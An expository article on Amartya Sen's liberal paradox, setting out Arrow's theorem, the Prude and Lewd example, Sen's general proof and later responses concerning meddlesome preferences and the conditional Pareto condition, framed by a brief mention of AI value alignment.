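# Sen's Liberal Paradox and Impossibility Arguments about Utility in AI Value Alignment

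## How individual preferences are combined into a social choice

The liberal paradox is a theorem in social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective ranking or decision. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that no social choice rule can always respect unanimous preferences and also give at least two people the final say over one private matter each. Debates about artificial intelligence have since drawn on both Sen's theorem and other impossibility theorems. For example, Peter Eckersley argued against utility functions for AI systems using a theorem by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about ranking populations of different sizes.

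Social choice theory covers elections, committee votes, and judgments about which policy is best for a society as a whole. Sen's Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), describes the field's central question as how anyone can reach cogent judgments of the form "the society prefers this to that" when its members want such different things. French mathematicians took up the question in the late eighteenth century. The modern vocabulary comes mostly from the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who began publishing on the subject in 1950.

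### Social states, rankings and profiles

In this theory, people rank social states, which are full descriptions of how things could be for everyone. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow included the goods each person holds, the work each person does, the use of productive resources, and collective activities down to "the erection of statues to famous men". Two social states may differ in almost everything or in one small detail. Because the description is complete, it includes the colour of one person's bedroom wall, and everybody else can have a preference about that colour.

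Each person ranks the social states. Arrow assumed that each ranking covers every pair of states, with ties allowed, and is transitive, so someone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. He put no limit on people's reasons for their rankings, so one person might consider only their own consumption while another considers how equal incomes are.

A profile is a list giving every person's ranking. Arrow's illustration, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, has three people choosing among three options, and he suggested disarmament, cold war and hot war. Suppose their rankings are these:

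| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
| Person 2 | Cold war | Hot war | Disarmament |
| Person 3 | Hot war | Disarmament | Cold war |

A social choice rule is a procedure that turns each profile into a social ranking or a set of chosen states. An obvious one is pairwise majority voting, which ranks one state above another if more people prefer it. Persons 1 and 3 prefer disarmament to cold war, so disarmament ranks above cold war. Persons 1 and 2 prefer cold war to hot war, so cold war ranks above hot war. But persons 2 and 3 prefer hot war to disarmament, so hot war ranks above disarmament. The result is a cycle, a chain of strict rankings that returns to its start, so every state in it is ranked below another.

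With a cycle there is no best option, because whatever the three choose, two of them would prefer the same alternative. Voting in rounds produces an answer, but the order of the rounds determines which one. If they first vote on disarmament against cold war, disarmament wins and then loses to hot war. If they start with cold war against hot war, cold war wins and then loses to disarmament.

Whether majority voting produces a cycle depends on the profile. If person 3 swaps their second and third choices, so that they prefer cold war to disarmament, majority voting puts cold war first, hot war second and disarmament third, with no cycle. The options then lie on a line from most peaceful to most warlike, and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a cycle when everyone's preferences have this shape,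 a result covered in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

### Conditions on a rule

Majority voting is one of many possible rules for combining preferences. If three people each vote for one of two options, there are eight possible combinations of votes, called profiles. A rule assigns each profile the first option, the second option or a tie, so there are 3^8 = 6,561 possible rules. With more people or options, there are too many rules to inspect one at a time. Arrow instead wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet and asked which rules meet them.

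One condition is unrestricted domain, the requirement that the rule give an answer for every logically possible profile. A person can rank three states in 13 ways if ties count, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, a figure worked out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014). Arrow imposed this condition because whoever designs the rule does not yet know what people will want. When the designer does know something about that, the condition can be stronger than necessary. If people are dividing a pie and each cares only about the size of their own slice, no one will report preferring a smaller slice, so the rule doesn't need to cover profiles in which someone does.

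The Pareto condition, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, requires the rule to rank one state above another if everyone strictly prefers the first. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) gives the matching version for rules that choose states without ranking them, under which a rule never selects a state if everyone strictly prefers some particular other state. Sen used this weak form of the condition, which does not apply if even one person disagrees or is indifferent. It does not determine the ranking of any pair of options in the table above, because in no pair do all three people prefer the same option.

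The Pareto condition seems very hard to reject. Arrow thought that only "a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want" could dispute it. Sen recounted that, from the 1940s, welfare economists relied on unanimous improvement as their one basic test of whether a change was good for society. The test gives no guidance on distribution, since two people will rarely both support a transfer from one to the other.

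Sen's theorem also needs a definition of individual power. A person is decisive over a pair of states if the social ranking of that pair follows that person's preference at every profile, whatever the others want. Being on the winning side at some profiles is not enough. A dictator, in Arrow's technical sense, is decisive over every pair, which is far more power than being decisive over one.

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

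Economists often represent a ranking by numbers called utilities, with higher numbers for preferred states. If the utilities are ordinal, only their order matters. For person 1, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for disarmament, cold war and hot war would describe the same preferences as 100, 2 and 1. If the utilities are cardinal, we can also compare the differences between them, such as whether person 1's step from hot war to cold war is bigger than the step from cold war to disarmament, and by how much. The unit and zero point are still arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, so multiplying all of one person's numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, does not change what they describe.

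It is tempting to break the cycle by adding. Suppose the three people have the following cardinal utilities, which fit the rankings in the first table:

| | Disarmament | Cold war | Hot war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Person 3 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| Sum with person 3's numbers doubled | 16 | 18 | 24 |

Adding up people's utilities always produces a ranking without cycles, and in this example cold war has the highest total. But doubling person 3's utilities changes only the unit of measurement. The doubled numbers represent person 3's preferences equally well, yet they give hot war the highest total. No one person's preferences can determine which total is right.

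Adding up people's utilities requires a common unit, some basis for treating a one-point gain for person 3 as equal to a one-point gain for person 1. Theorists call this an interpersonal comparison of utility. The zero points don't need to match as long as the same people exist in every state, because adding 100 to all of person 3's numbers raises every total by 100 and doesn't change the ranking.

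By the time Arrow wrote, most economists had given up on comparing utility between people. Lionel Robbins had argued in the 1930s that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind", and Arrow likewise held that such comparisons have no meaning, so he worked only with ordinal rankings. Sen came to think this went too far. In his Nobel lecture he pointed out that most people can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without claiming to measure everyone's utility on an exact common scale. Such rough comparisons are often enough for a definite social judgment.

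### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule using only ordinal rankings does better than majority voting. He required the rule to satisfy unrestricted domain and the Pareto condition, and to produce a complete and transitive ranking, which rules out cycles. He also required that nobody be a dictator and that the social ranking of any two states depend only on how people rank those two, a condition he called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pairwise majority voting meets all of these conditions except transitivity. Arrow proved that no rule meets them all when there are three or more states and at least two but finitely many people. Sen's 1970 paper also assumes complete social states, ordinal rankings and a rule that must work for every profile.

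Sen proved that Arrow's impossibility result still holds when the rule uses cardinal utilities but cannot compare them between people. The impossibility disappears if such comparisons are possible, even if they show only who is better off than whom.

### Sen's complaint about majority rule

Sen started from a different objection to majority voting, that it is illiberal. If two social states differ only in whether your walls are pink or white, and you prefer pink, Sen wrote that society should let you have pink, even if a majority of the community would prefer white. He argued that whether you sleep on your back or your belly should also be up to you, however many people are "nosey" enough to have a view.

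Majority voting cannot guarantee individuals the final say over private matters, because it uses only the number of people on each side of a pair. It treats a choice about a tax the same way as a choice about the color of someone's walls. Arrow granted the common intuition that a person's preferences about matters that are "none of his business" should not count, but replied that deciding which preferences are relevant is itself a value judgment. He wrote that there is no formal difference between a man's dislike of factory smoke ruining his grounds and his extreme distaste for heathenism in Central Africa.

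Sen made the value judgment a condition. If the wall is yours, you should be decisive over the pair of states that differ only in its colour. Arrow's conditions had ruled out anyone being decisive over every pair of states. Sen required only that at least two people each be decisive over one pair, but even this extremely weak demand conflicts with the Pareto condition.

### Two ways in which it can be impossible to satisfy everyone

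"It is impossible to satisfy everyone" can mean that when people's wishes conflict, someone will be disappointed, as when you want pink walls and your neighbour wants them white. We don't need a theorem to show this, and it isn't a fault in the rule used to decide.

The same words can also mean that no rule meets a stated list of conditions for every profile. Whether that is true does not depend on how many people are disappointed. When person 3 swapped two choices in the example above, majority voting gave a consistent ranking with cold war on top, although persons 1 and 3 both missed their favourite. A dictatorship may disappoint everyone but the dictator, yet it meets all of Arrow's conditions except the ban on dictators. In the original profile, majority voting would produce a cycle even if none of the three people minded losing.

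Arrow's, Sen's and Arrhenius's theorems are all of this second kind, but Arrhenius's conditions apply to a ranking of populations rather than to a rule based on people's preferences.

Such a theorem shows only that each rule violates some condition for at least one profile. There may be no trouble at many other profiles, and Arrow stressed that the paradox "need not occur". For majority voting, how often trouble arises depends heavily on the preferences people tend to have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if all profiles are equally likely, cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options grow, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

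Unlike a plain clash of wishes, an impossibility result can be avoided by weakening a condition, ruling out some preference profiles or giving the rule more information. Sen was not alarmed that impossibility theorems are so common in social choice theory. Each added condition eliminates some rules, and when only one rule is left, one more condition can eliminate it too. He thought the real issue was whether the conditions are reasonable to impose.

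## Sen's theorem and its proof

Sen kept two of Arrow's conditions. Unrestricted domain requires the rule to cover every profile, and the Pareto condition requires it to follow unanimous strict preferences. He added minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each be decisive over at least one pair of different states. A decisive person's preference settles the social ranking of the pair whichever state they prefer, so the condition favours neither state. In a 1971 reply to critics, Sen contrasted such conditions, which concern how the social ranking depends on people's preferences, with fixed judgments such as "the less bloody action is better", which hold whatever people prefer.

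Sen also required every finite set of states to contain a best one, meaning a state that ranks at least as high as each of the others, so that society always has something to choose. For a ranking that covers every pair, this is the same as having no cycles. A cycle, as in the voting example, has no best state. Conversely, if a finite set has no best state, then each state in it has another above it, so moving up repeatedly must eventually lead back to an earlier state, which makes a cycle.

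The theorem is that no social choice rule meets all three conditions and always produces a ranking without cycles.

### Prude, Lewd and one copy of a novel

Sen's example has two people and a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel. One person is prudish and the other is lewd, so call them Prude and Lewd. There are three social states, which are otherwise identical:

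- p: Prude reads the book.
- l: Lewd reads the book.
- n: no one reads it.

Prude thinks the book indecent and would like nobody to read it. But if someone must, Prude would rather suffer through it than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read the book, but likes the idea of Prude having to read it even more. Their rankings are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
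| Prude | n | p | l |
| Lewd | p | l | n |

The states l and n differ only in whether Lewd reads the book, so a liberal would leave the choice between them to Lewd. Lewd prefers l, so l must rank above n. The states n and p differ only in whether Prude reads it, so that choice is left to Prude, who prefers n, and n must rank above p. The states p and l differ in what both people do, so neither person has a right over that pair. Both prefer p to l, so the Pareto condition ranks p above l.

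Society therefore ranks p above l, l above n, and n above p, which is a cycle. If it chooses n, it keeps Lewd from reading a book that Lewd wants to read and no one else would be reading. If it chooses p, it makes Prude read a book that Prude would rather not read. If it chooses l, it respects both rights, but both people would have preferred p. When each person decides whether to read the book, the outcome is l, because Prude refuses it and Lewd takes it.

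The rule could respect either right alone and still satisfy the Pareto condition. If only Lewd had a right, the rule could adopt Lewd's ranking of p, l, n, and if only Prude had one, it could adopt Prude's ranking of n, p, l.

### The general proof

The example shows that the conditions conflict when Prude and Lewd hold those particular rights. To prove the theorem, we need to show that the conditions conflict whichever two people are decisive and whichever pairs they are decisive over. Christian Geist (2009), in lecture slides on Sen's paper, divides the proof into three cases. Let person 1 be decisive over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. The two pairs may coincide, share one state or share none. In each case, unrestricted domain lets us choose any profile, so we only need to find one for which the conditions conflict.

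Suppose the pairs coincide, so that both people are decisive over x and y. If person 1 prefers x to y and person 2 prefers y to x, the rule must rank x above y and also y above x, which is a contradiction. This follows from their decisiveness alone, without the Pareto condition.

Now suppose the pairs share one state. Decisiveness works in both directions, so we can label the states in a pair either way. Call the shared state x. Person 1 is decisive over x and y, and person 2 over x and z. Let person 1 rank them x, y, z, and let person 2 rank them y, z, x. Person 1's right puts x above y. Both people prefer y to z, so the Pareto condition puts y above z. Person 2's right puts z above x, which completes a cycle. Prude and Lewd are an example, with n as x, p as y and l as z.

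Finally, suppose the pairs (x, y) and (z, w) have no state in common. Let person 1 rank the four states w, x, y, z, and let person 2 rank them y, z, w, x. Then:

1. Person 1 prefers x to y and is decisive over that pair, so x ranks above y.
2. Both people prefer y to z, so y ranks above z.
3. Person 2 prefers z to w and is decisive over that pair, so z ranks above w.
4. Both people prefer w to x, so w ranks above x.

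Each of the four states is ranked below another, so none is best. This covers every way two pairs can overlap, so the theorem follows.

The case with four separate states is harder to picture, because it needs something besides the two private matters to vary. Suppose the town may or may not build a park, and the four states are these:

| State | Person 1 sleeps on their | Person 2's walls are | Park |
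|---|---|---|---|
| x | back | white | no |
| y | belly | white | no |
| z | back | pink | yes |
| w | back | white | yes |

The states x and y differ only in how person 1 sleeps, and z and w differ only in the colour of person 2's walls. Person 1 likes sleeping on their back and would like a park, but would give up both to keep person 2's walls from being pink, so they rank the states w, x, y, z from best to worst. Person 2 likes pink walls and parks, but above all wants person 1 to sleep on their belly, so they rank the states y, z, w, x. Both prefer w to x because they want the park if person 1 sleeps on their back and the walls are white. Both also prefer y to z, although y has no park. Person 1's right puts x above y and person 2's right puts z above w, which forms a cycle with the unanimous preferences even though each right concerns only its owner's bedroom.

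Gammie (2008), in *Some classical results in Social Choice Theory*, wrote out the theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. The formal version treats each way the two people's pairs of states can match up as a separate case, which gives seven cases: two in which the pairs coincide, four in which they share one state and one in which they share none. Gammie considers the key observation to be that two decisive people and the Pareto condition are enough to complete Condorcet's voting cycle. Majorities supplied all three links of that cycle in the previous section's example of disarmament, cold war and hot war, whereas in Sen's proof individual rights supply two of the links and unanimity supplies the rest.

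### Larger groups and one-way rights

The theorem holds for any group of two or more people. A decisive person's preference settles the ranking of their pair whatever the others want, so additional people could break only the links in the cycle that come from unanimity. Unrestricted domain lets us choose a profile in which they don't, such as one where everyone else has the same ranking as person 2. If a million neighbours join Prude and Lewd and all prefer p to l, the cycle remains wherever the neighbours place n. Unlike Arrow's proof, this one also works for infinitely many people.

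If even one neighbour prefers l to p, the Pareto condition no longer applies to that pair. The rule can then rank l first, n second and p third, which respects both rights and every unanimous preference. This particular clash may therefore be rare in a large and varied society, although the theorem still holds.

Adding more social states doesn't avoid the impossibility either. The states in the cycle still have no best member, and if everyone ranks the added states below them, the Pareto condition prevents any added state from being best.

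The proof also uses only one direction of each right. In the novel example, it needs Lewd's right to read the book and Prude's right not to read it, but not Lewd's right to refuse it or Prude's right to read it. As Geist showed, the theorem therefore holds under a still weaker condition, in which person 1 can only secure x over y and person 2 can only secure z over w. The only proviso is that x must differ from z, and y from w. Otherwise both rights might promote the same state or both might demote the same state, and they need not form a cycle with the Pareto condition.

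### What the theorem needs from Arrow

The two theorems overlap, but neither is simply a stronger version of the other:

| | Arrow | Sen |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles covered | All | All |
| Unanimous preferences | Pareto condition | Pareto condition |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Required | Not required |
| Individual power | Nobody is decisive over every pair | At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair |
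| Social ranking | Complete and transitive | Complete and free of cycles |

Sen's minimal liberalism is a stronger condition than Arrow's ban on dictators, because if one person were decisive over every pair, nobody else could be decisive over any. Minimal liberalism requires two decisive people because, as Gammie pointed out, a dictatorship would satisfy a version that required only one.

In exchange, Sen could do without independence of irrelevant alternatives, a condition that connects different profiles. Under this condition, if people change their minds about n but not about p and l, the social ranking of p and l stays the same. Arrow's proof needs such connections, but Sen's proof uses only one profile, where the rights and the Pareto condition directly determine every ranking in the cycle.

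Violating independence doesn't exempt a rule from Sen's theorem. For example, one rule gives each state two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third, then ranks states by their totals. It violates independence because moving n up or down in people's rankings can change the order of p and l. In the story of the novel, it gives p three points, n two and l one. This ranking is consistent, but it overrides both rights because it puts p above n although Prude prefers n, and n above l although Lewd prefers l.

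Sen also did not require the social ranking to be transitive. Transitivity rules out cycles, but it also requires that if l ties with n and n ties with p, then l ties with p. A ranking without cycles can violate this. For example, one rule ranks a state above another only if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, and otherwise ranks them as tied. This rule puts p above l, because Prude and Lewd both prefer p, and ties n with both p and l, because Prude and Lewd disagree about n. The resulting ranking isn't transitive, but p and n both count as best, so there is still a best state to choose.

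Gammie proved, following Sen's book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), that this rule satisfies Arrow's other conditions and always leaves a best state when the number of states is finite. Arrow's impossibility therefore disappears if we require only a ranking without cycles, although the rule is not very useful, since one dissenter can turn any comparison into a tie. Sen's impossibility remains. Under this rule, l and n tie even though Lewd prefers l, so Lewd is not decisive over them.

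We could go further and allow cycles, in which case, Geist noted, the three conditions are compatible as long as the two people's pairs don't coincide. Society would choose p over l, l over n, and n over p. This works if only two states are ever available. When all three are available, society must choose in some other way, and it might pick p.

Geist called this a kind of cheating, because the conditions cover only comparisons between two states and leave the choice from all three unconstrained. We can restate the conditions so that they apply to choices. If everyone prefers one available state to another, society may not choose the second. If someone decisive over two available states prefers one of them, society may not choose the other. These conditions rule out p because Prude prefers n to p, n because Lewd prefers l to n, and l because both prefer p to l. Society then has no state it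 may choose, so the impossibility returns.

Comparing utility between people was another way out of Arrow's theorem, but Sen explained in his Nobel lecture that it does not resolve the liberal paradox. You have a claim to decide about your private life because it is yours, whether or not you care about it more intensely than your neighbours do. A unanimous preference doesn't depend on intensity either. Each link of the cycle in the proof follows from how people rank two states, so attaching numbers to the rankings doesn't remove any link.

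### How little liberalism the theorem assumes

An impossibility theorem is stronger when its conditions are weaker, because it then excludes more rules. Sen wanted to express individual liberty "in an extremely weak form", and minimal liberalism is far weaker than what a liberal would accept. It guarantees rights to two people and may leave everyone else with none. Sen's paper also contains a version that gives every person a pair of alternatives to decide between. Any rule that satisfies that version also satisfies the weaker one, so the theorem covers both.

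Deciding one pair of social states is also much less than deciding one private matter. A social state is a complete description of society, so each private matter involves a separate pair of states for every way the rest of the world could be. Suppose that, besides your sleeping position, ten yes-or-no questions are open, such as whether to build a park. Then 2^10 = 1,024 pairs of states differ only in whether you sleep on your back or your belly. A liberal would presumably want your preference to decide all of these pairs, but minimal liberalism requires it to decide only one.

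The formal condition is not limited to private matters. Two officials who each had the final say over one public decision would also satisfy it, and their powers would conflict with the Pareto condition in the same way. Someone might want the condition in order to protect private life, but the proof doesn't rely on that interpretation.

In 1971 the economists Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham accepted Sen's proof but argued that he had misdefined liberalism. In their view, there is no general presumption in favour of individual freedom once one person's choices affect the welfare of others. Prude minds what Lewd reads, so on this view liberalism has no bearing on the case.

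Sen replied that such a liberalism adds nothing to the Pareto condition, because it protects your freedom to act only when nobody objects. He thought a typical problem for liberals arises when someone wants to read a book, wear a dress or express an opinion and other people think they shouldn't. A principle that doesn't apply in those cases protects neither minorities nor privacy, and Sen called it an "empty box".

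This reply is convincing against Hillinger and Lapham's definition. It doesn't establish that decisiveness over social states is the best way to describe a right, and later critics denied that it is. Sen tried to avoid disputes about the word "liberal". In the original paper he wrote that many people hold the value behind his condition, and that whether they are best described as liberals is not crucial. He later renamed the condition "minimal libertarianism" and then "minimal liberty".

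The same structure also appears in the republican account of freedom defended by the philosopher Philip Pettit, on which people are free when nobody has the power to interfere with them at will. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* formalizes this kind of freedom, finds it very similar to minimal liberalism, and derives a version of Sen's paradox for it.

### The moral Sen drew

Sen concluded in 1970 that "in a very basic sense liberal values conflict with the Pareto principle", which says that society should never choose a state when everyone prefers another. He argued that economists who took the principle seriously, as most did, would have trouble holding even very mild liberal values consistently, and that people who held such values might have to give up the principle.

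This was surprising because many people had regarded the Pareto condition as an expression of individual liberty. If everyone prefers x to y, choosing x seems to interfere with nobody. That is true when there are only two states, because a unanimous preference includes the preference of anyone with a right over the pair. With three states, unanimity and rights can conflict, since unanimity may settle one pair while rights settle the others. Sen wrote that the consequences of the Pareto condition can then be "deeply illiberal". For example, if society picks p because both people prefer it to l, Prude ends up reading a book that Prude had the right not to read.

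The theorem doesn't determine which condition should be weakened or dropped. The proof uses the Pareto condition and the two rights in the same way, and removing any one of them breaks the cycle. In his Nobel lecture, Sen said the main point of the paradox was to identify a possible conflict. He argued that once people recognize the conflict, they should treat each claim as qualified by the importance of the other, and that the right balance may depend on the priorities the people involved would endorse. By then he had proposed limits on which unanimous preferences should count.

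Sen also suggests in the 1970 paper that the ultimate guarantee of individual liberty may lie in people developing values that respect each other's personal choices, rather than only in a better rule. If each stopped caring what the other read, Prude would be indifferent between l and n, and Lewd between p and n. Prude would then rank l above p, so they would no longer both prefer p to l, and society could let Lewd have the book without overriding anyone's right or any unanimous preference.

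## Meddlesome preferences and the limits of unanimity

The social preference in the Prude and Lewd example forms a cycle because each of them has strong views about what the other reads. One way to avoid the cycle is to exclude some of these preferences, so that the rule has fewer profiles to cover. Another is to cover every profile but ignore a unanimous preference when someone who holds it does not want it to count.

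### When meddling outweighs one's own affairs

A meddlesome preference is a preference about a matter in someone else's private sphere. Most people have a few, and these are usually harmless. In *Liberal Values and Independence* (1975), Julian Blau showed that with two people the paradox arises only if each cares more about the other's private matter than about their own.

A ranking is sometimes enough to compare the strength of two preferences, without cardinal utilities. If someone ranks four states w, x, y, z from best to worst, the drop from w to z includes the drop from x to y, plus the drops from w to x and from y to z. Their preference for w over z is therefore stronger than their preference for x over y, whatever numbers we attach to the states. By Blau's test, someone's meddling outweighs their concern for their own affairs if they oppose another person's choice and the drop at stake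 in that choice contains the drop at stake in their own.

Prude ranks the states, from best to worst, as n (nobody reads the book), p (Prude reads it) and l (Lewd reads it). Prude puts l below p, and so minds Lewd reading the book more than having to read it. Lewd ranks the states p, l, n, and cares more about making Prude read the book (p over n) than about reading it (l over n).

A cycle arises only if both people have meddlesome preferences of this kind. In the four-state case of the general proof, person 1's own choice is between x and y, and person 2's is between z and w. The cycle requires person 1 to rank the states w, x, y, z from best to worst, so that person 2's options are further apart in person 1's ranking than person 1's own. Person 2 must rank them y, z, w, x, which likewise puts person 1's options further apart than person 2's own. If either person cares more about their own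 affairs than the other's, there is no cycle.

This suggests excluding only the preference profiles in which both people care more about each other's choices than about their own. That is much less demanding than asking everyone to stop minding what others do. Prude could still dislike Lewd reading the book, as long as Prude disliked being the reader even more. Prude's ranking would then be n, l, p, and society could rank l first, n second and p third without overriding a right or a unanimous preference.

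### How often the conflict arises

If Prude and Lewd can each have any strict ranking of the three states, there are 6 × 6 = 36 profiles, and only the 2 that produce a cycle are excluded. A cycle through three states can run in only two directions, and each direction arises from only one profile, because each person's right and the unanimous preference together fix that person's whole ranking. One of these profiles is the one in Sen's story. The other produces the reverse cycle, which puts l above p, p above n, and n above l. In that profile, Prude ranks the states l, p, n and Lewd ranks them n, l, p, so Prude would most like Lewd to read the book and Lewd would most like nobody to read it.

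*The Probability of Sen's Liberal Paradox*, by Dougherty and Edward, reports that Blau made a similar count for two people and four states, with ties allowed, and found a conflict at only 4 of the 75 × 75 = 5,625 profiles. He conjectured that the share would fall as the number of people grew. In the novel example, it does fall if the extra people have no rights. Unanimity then requires each of them to prefer p to l, which half of all strict rankings do, so each extra person halves the share. With ten extra people, 1 profile in 18,432 produces a cycle.

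Dougherty and Edward found that when everyone has rights, conflicts become more common as the number of people grows. They placed people and 50 social states at random points in a square and assumed that each person prefers states nearer their own point. They made each person decisive over some randomly chosen pairs of states and checked for a conflict in 500,000 trials of each kind. With one pair each, conflicts occurred in 1.5% of trials for 3 people, 27.4% for 41 people and 70.3% for 60 people. With ten pairs each, they occurred in 67.6% of trials for 3 people and, after rounding, 100% for 41.

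These figures are weak evidence about unanimity in large groups. In the simulations, 3 people agreed on about 432 of the 1,225 pairs of states, but 41 people agreed on fewer than 4. Most of the conflicts in the larger groups were therefore between one person's rights and another's. The simulations also gave people the final say over random pairs, whereas a liberal would give you the final say only over pairs that differ in your private affairs.

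Real preferences also don't resemble random draws. Disapproval of other people's reading, worship or sex lives tends to be shared by whole communities. The troublesome profiles could therefore be more common than we would estimate by counting them, or less common where people have learned to leave each other alone.

One such profile is enough for Sen's theorem, so rarity does not refute it. But rarity affects how much the theorem should worry anyone designing a rule. A rule for Prude and Lewd can respect both rights everywhere and go against a unanimous preference at only 2 profiles out of 36. Many people would accept that, though they might be less comfortable if those 2 profiles came up often.

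### Three neighbours

Blau's test stops working when a third person has rights too. Suppose three neighbours each decide whether to put a gnome in their own front garden. Each values their own gnome at 3 points and loses 2 points for every gnome next door. The points are only a convenient way to generate rankings. Consider four of the possible states:

| State | Who has a gnome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
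|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Everyone | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| b | Persons 2 and 3 | −4 | 1 | 1 |
| c | Person 3 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| d | No one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

States a and b differ only in person 1's gnome, b and c only in person 2's, and c and d only in person 3's. Person 1 prefers a to b, person 2 prefers b to c, and person 3 prefers c to d. If each neighbour is decisive about their own garden, a ranks above b, b above c, and c above d. But all three prefer d to a, which completes a cycle.

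Unlike Prude and Lewd, each neighbour cares more about their own gnome than about any other single gnome, so nobody is meddlesome by Blau's test. But each neighbour's two mild objections add up to 4 points, which is more than the 3 points they gain from their own gnome. With only two neighbours and the same numbers, both would prefer two gnomes to none, and there would be no conflict. In larger groups, then, a restriction on preferences has to limit the combined weight of each person's objections, which is harder to determine from a ranking.

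A stronger restriction does work for any number of people. Craven (1982), in *Liberalism and Individual Preferences*, proposed treating liberalism as a feature of people's preferences instead of the rule. On his definition, you are liberal towards your neighbour if, on a matter private to your neighbour, you prefer whatever they prefer. A liberal Prude would rank l above n because Lewd does. The rule then doesn't have to protect Lewd from Prude, and the Pareto condition can apply without limits.

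The drawback is that nobody has a right any more. Under majority voting, Craven noted, your preference about your own walls prevails only if at least half of society is liberal towards you. He considered this realistic, since groups tend to lose their rights when enough powerful people oppose them. That may be true of politics, but Sen's condition was meant to describe what a liberal society should guarantee, and people with illiberal neighbours need that guarantee most.

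When people's preferences depend on each other's, there may also be no consistent set of rankings for them to hold. If you always want what I want for my socks, and I always want the opposite of what you want, no pair of rankings fits us both. Craven proved that this cannot happen if all such links are liberal and no single person's liberal commitments clash with each other. Your commitments would clash if you deferred to one person over a and b, a second over b and c, and a third over a and c, because their preferences might form a cycle that you would have to adopt as your own ranking.

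### Preferences that people do not want to count

In *Liberty, Unanimity and Rights* (1976), Sen instead left people's preferences as they were and changed the Pareto condition. Someone can prefer a state without wanting society to act on that preference. Lewd might enjoy the idea of Prude struggling through the novel and still think this enjoyment is no reason to make it happen.

Sen's conditional Pareto condition requires the rule to rank one state above another if everyone prefers the first and wants that preference to count. He showed that a rule can satisfy both this condition and individual rights at every profile if at least one person respects everybody's rights. Suzumura later called such a person a liberal individual, who claims "only those parts of his preferences to count which are compatible" with what others prefer in their own protected spheres.

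If everyone's preferences over the pairs on which they are decisive do not together form a cycle, some complete ranking of the states agrees with all of them. Suppose the respectful person wants their own preferences to count only where they agree with this ranking. A unanimous preference then counts only if it also agrees with the ranking, because the respectful person is part of any unanimity. Society can therefore adopt the ranking and satisfy every right and the conditional Pareto condition.

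In the example of the novel, Lewd's right puts l above n and Prude's right puts n above p, so the ranking is l, n, p. Prude prefers n to p, n to l, and p to l, and only the first of these preferences agrees with the ranking. A respectful Prude would withdraw the preference for n over l, which concerns Lewd's reading. As Craven explained, Prude must also withdraw the preference for p over l, because together with the preference for n over p it implies a preference for n over l. The Pareto condition then no longer puts p above l.

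The respectful person doesn't have to be Prude or Lewd. One neighbour in a million can prevent the cycle by not wanting their own preference for p over l to count. Unanimity already gives one person this much influence, since a single neighbour who preferred l to p would also have prevented the cycle. The neighbour decides only whether everyone's preference for p over l is binding on society, not what Prude or Lewd reads.

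*On the Consistency of Libertarian Claims* (Suzumura 1978, corrected 1979) extended the result to systems in which people hold many rights. The rights must still be coherent, meaning that people's preferences over their own protected pairs do not form a cycle at any profile, because one respectful person cannot help if two people's rights already contradict each other.

A similar conflict can arise when a group must agree on facts. *A liberal paradox for judgment aggregation* shows that giving people the final say on propositions they know most about can clash with accepting whatever everyone believes. Suppose two engineers are inspecting a bridge. The first has the final say on whether a heavy lorry will cross it, and believes one will. The second has the final say on whether the bridge would collapse under such a lorry, and believes it would. Both believe that the bridge will stand, the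 first because it seems strong enough and the second because no lorry seems likely to come. If the group accepts both expert judgments and the unanimous one, it believes that the lorry will cross, that the bridge would collapse under it, and that the bridge will stand. If either engineer deferred to the other's expertise, they would no longer agree that the bridge will stand, just as one person's respect for rights removes the unanimous preference in Sen's result.

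Sen's solution does not preserve the original Pareto condition. The rule can still choose l when everyone prefers p. Sen accepted this, writing that in some cases the best solution "involves waiving the Pareto principle". His solution, like Blau's, also depends on an assumption about people's preferences. If Prude and Lewd both want all their preferences to count, and nobody else objects, the conflict remains.

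Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, doubted that much of the original Pareto condition is worth rescuing once someone wants to withhold a preference. Sen had argued that Lewd might be happier in p and yet refuse, on principle, to bring it about. If we define the Pareto condition by what makes people happier, choosing l then violates it. Chang replied that the same "conflict" arises with a single person who would enjoy a book but leaves it unread because of a moral commitment. Hardly anyone would say society should overrule that person for the sake of their enjoyment. If we instead define preference by what people would choose after weighing all their values, a Lewd who refuses p doesn't prefer it, so there is no unanimous preference to waive.

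Chang's argument is persuasive about Lewd's choices, but Sen was asking which preferences society should count. A person may sincerely prefer p, and even choose it if the choice were theirs, but still think it improper for a public rule to act on that preference, as judges often do about their own tastes.

### Looking at the reasons behind preferences

Sen held that unanimous preferences do not settle what is better for society, because it matters why people hold them. In an example that Chang describes, person 1 is poor and person 2 is rich. In state y, the government transfers some of person 2's wealth to person 1. In state z, it instead lets person 1 torture person 2, and person 1 enjoys it. Each person has the same utility in y as in z. Welfarism, the view that the goodness of a state depends only on people's utilities, therefore has to treat the two states as equally good. Sen thought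 that the source of the enjoyment obviously matters.

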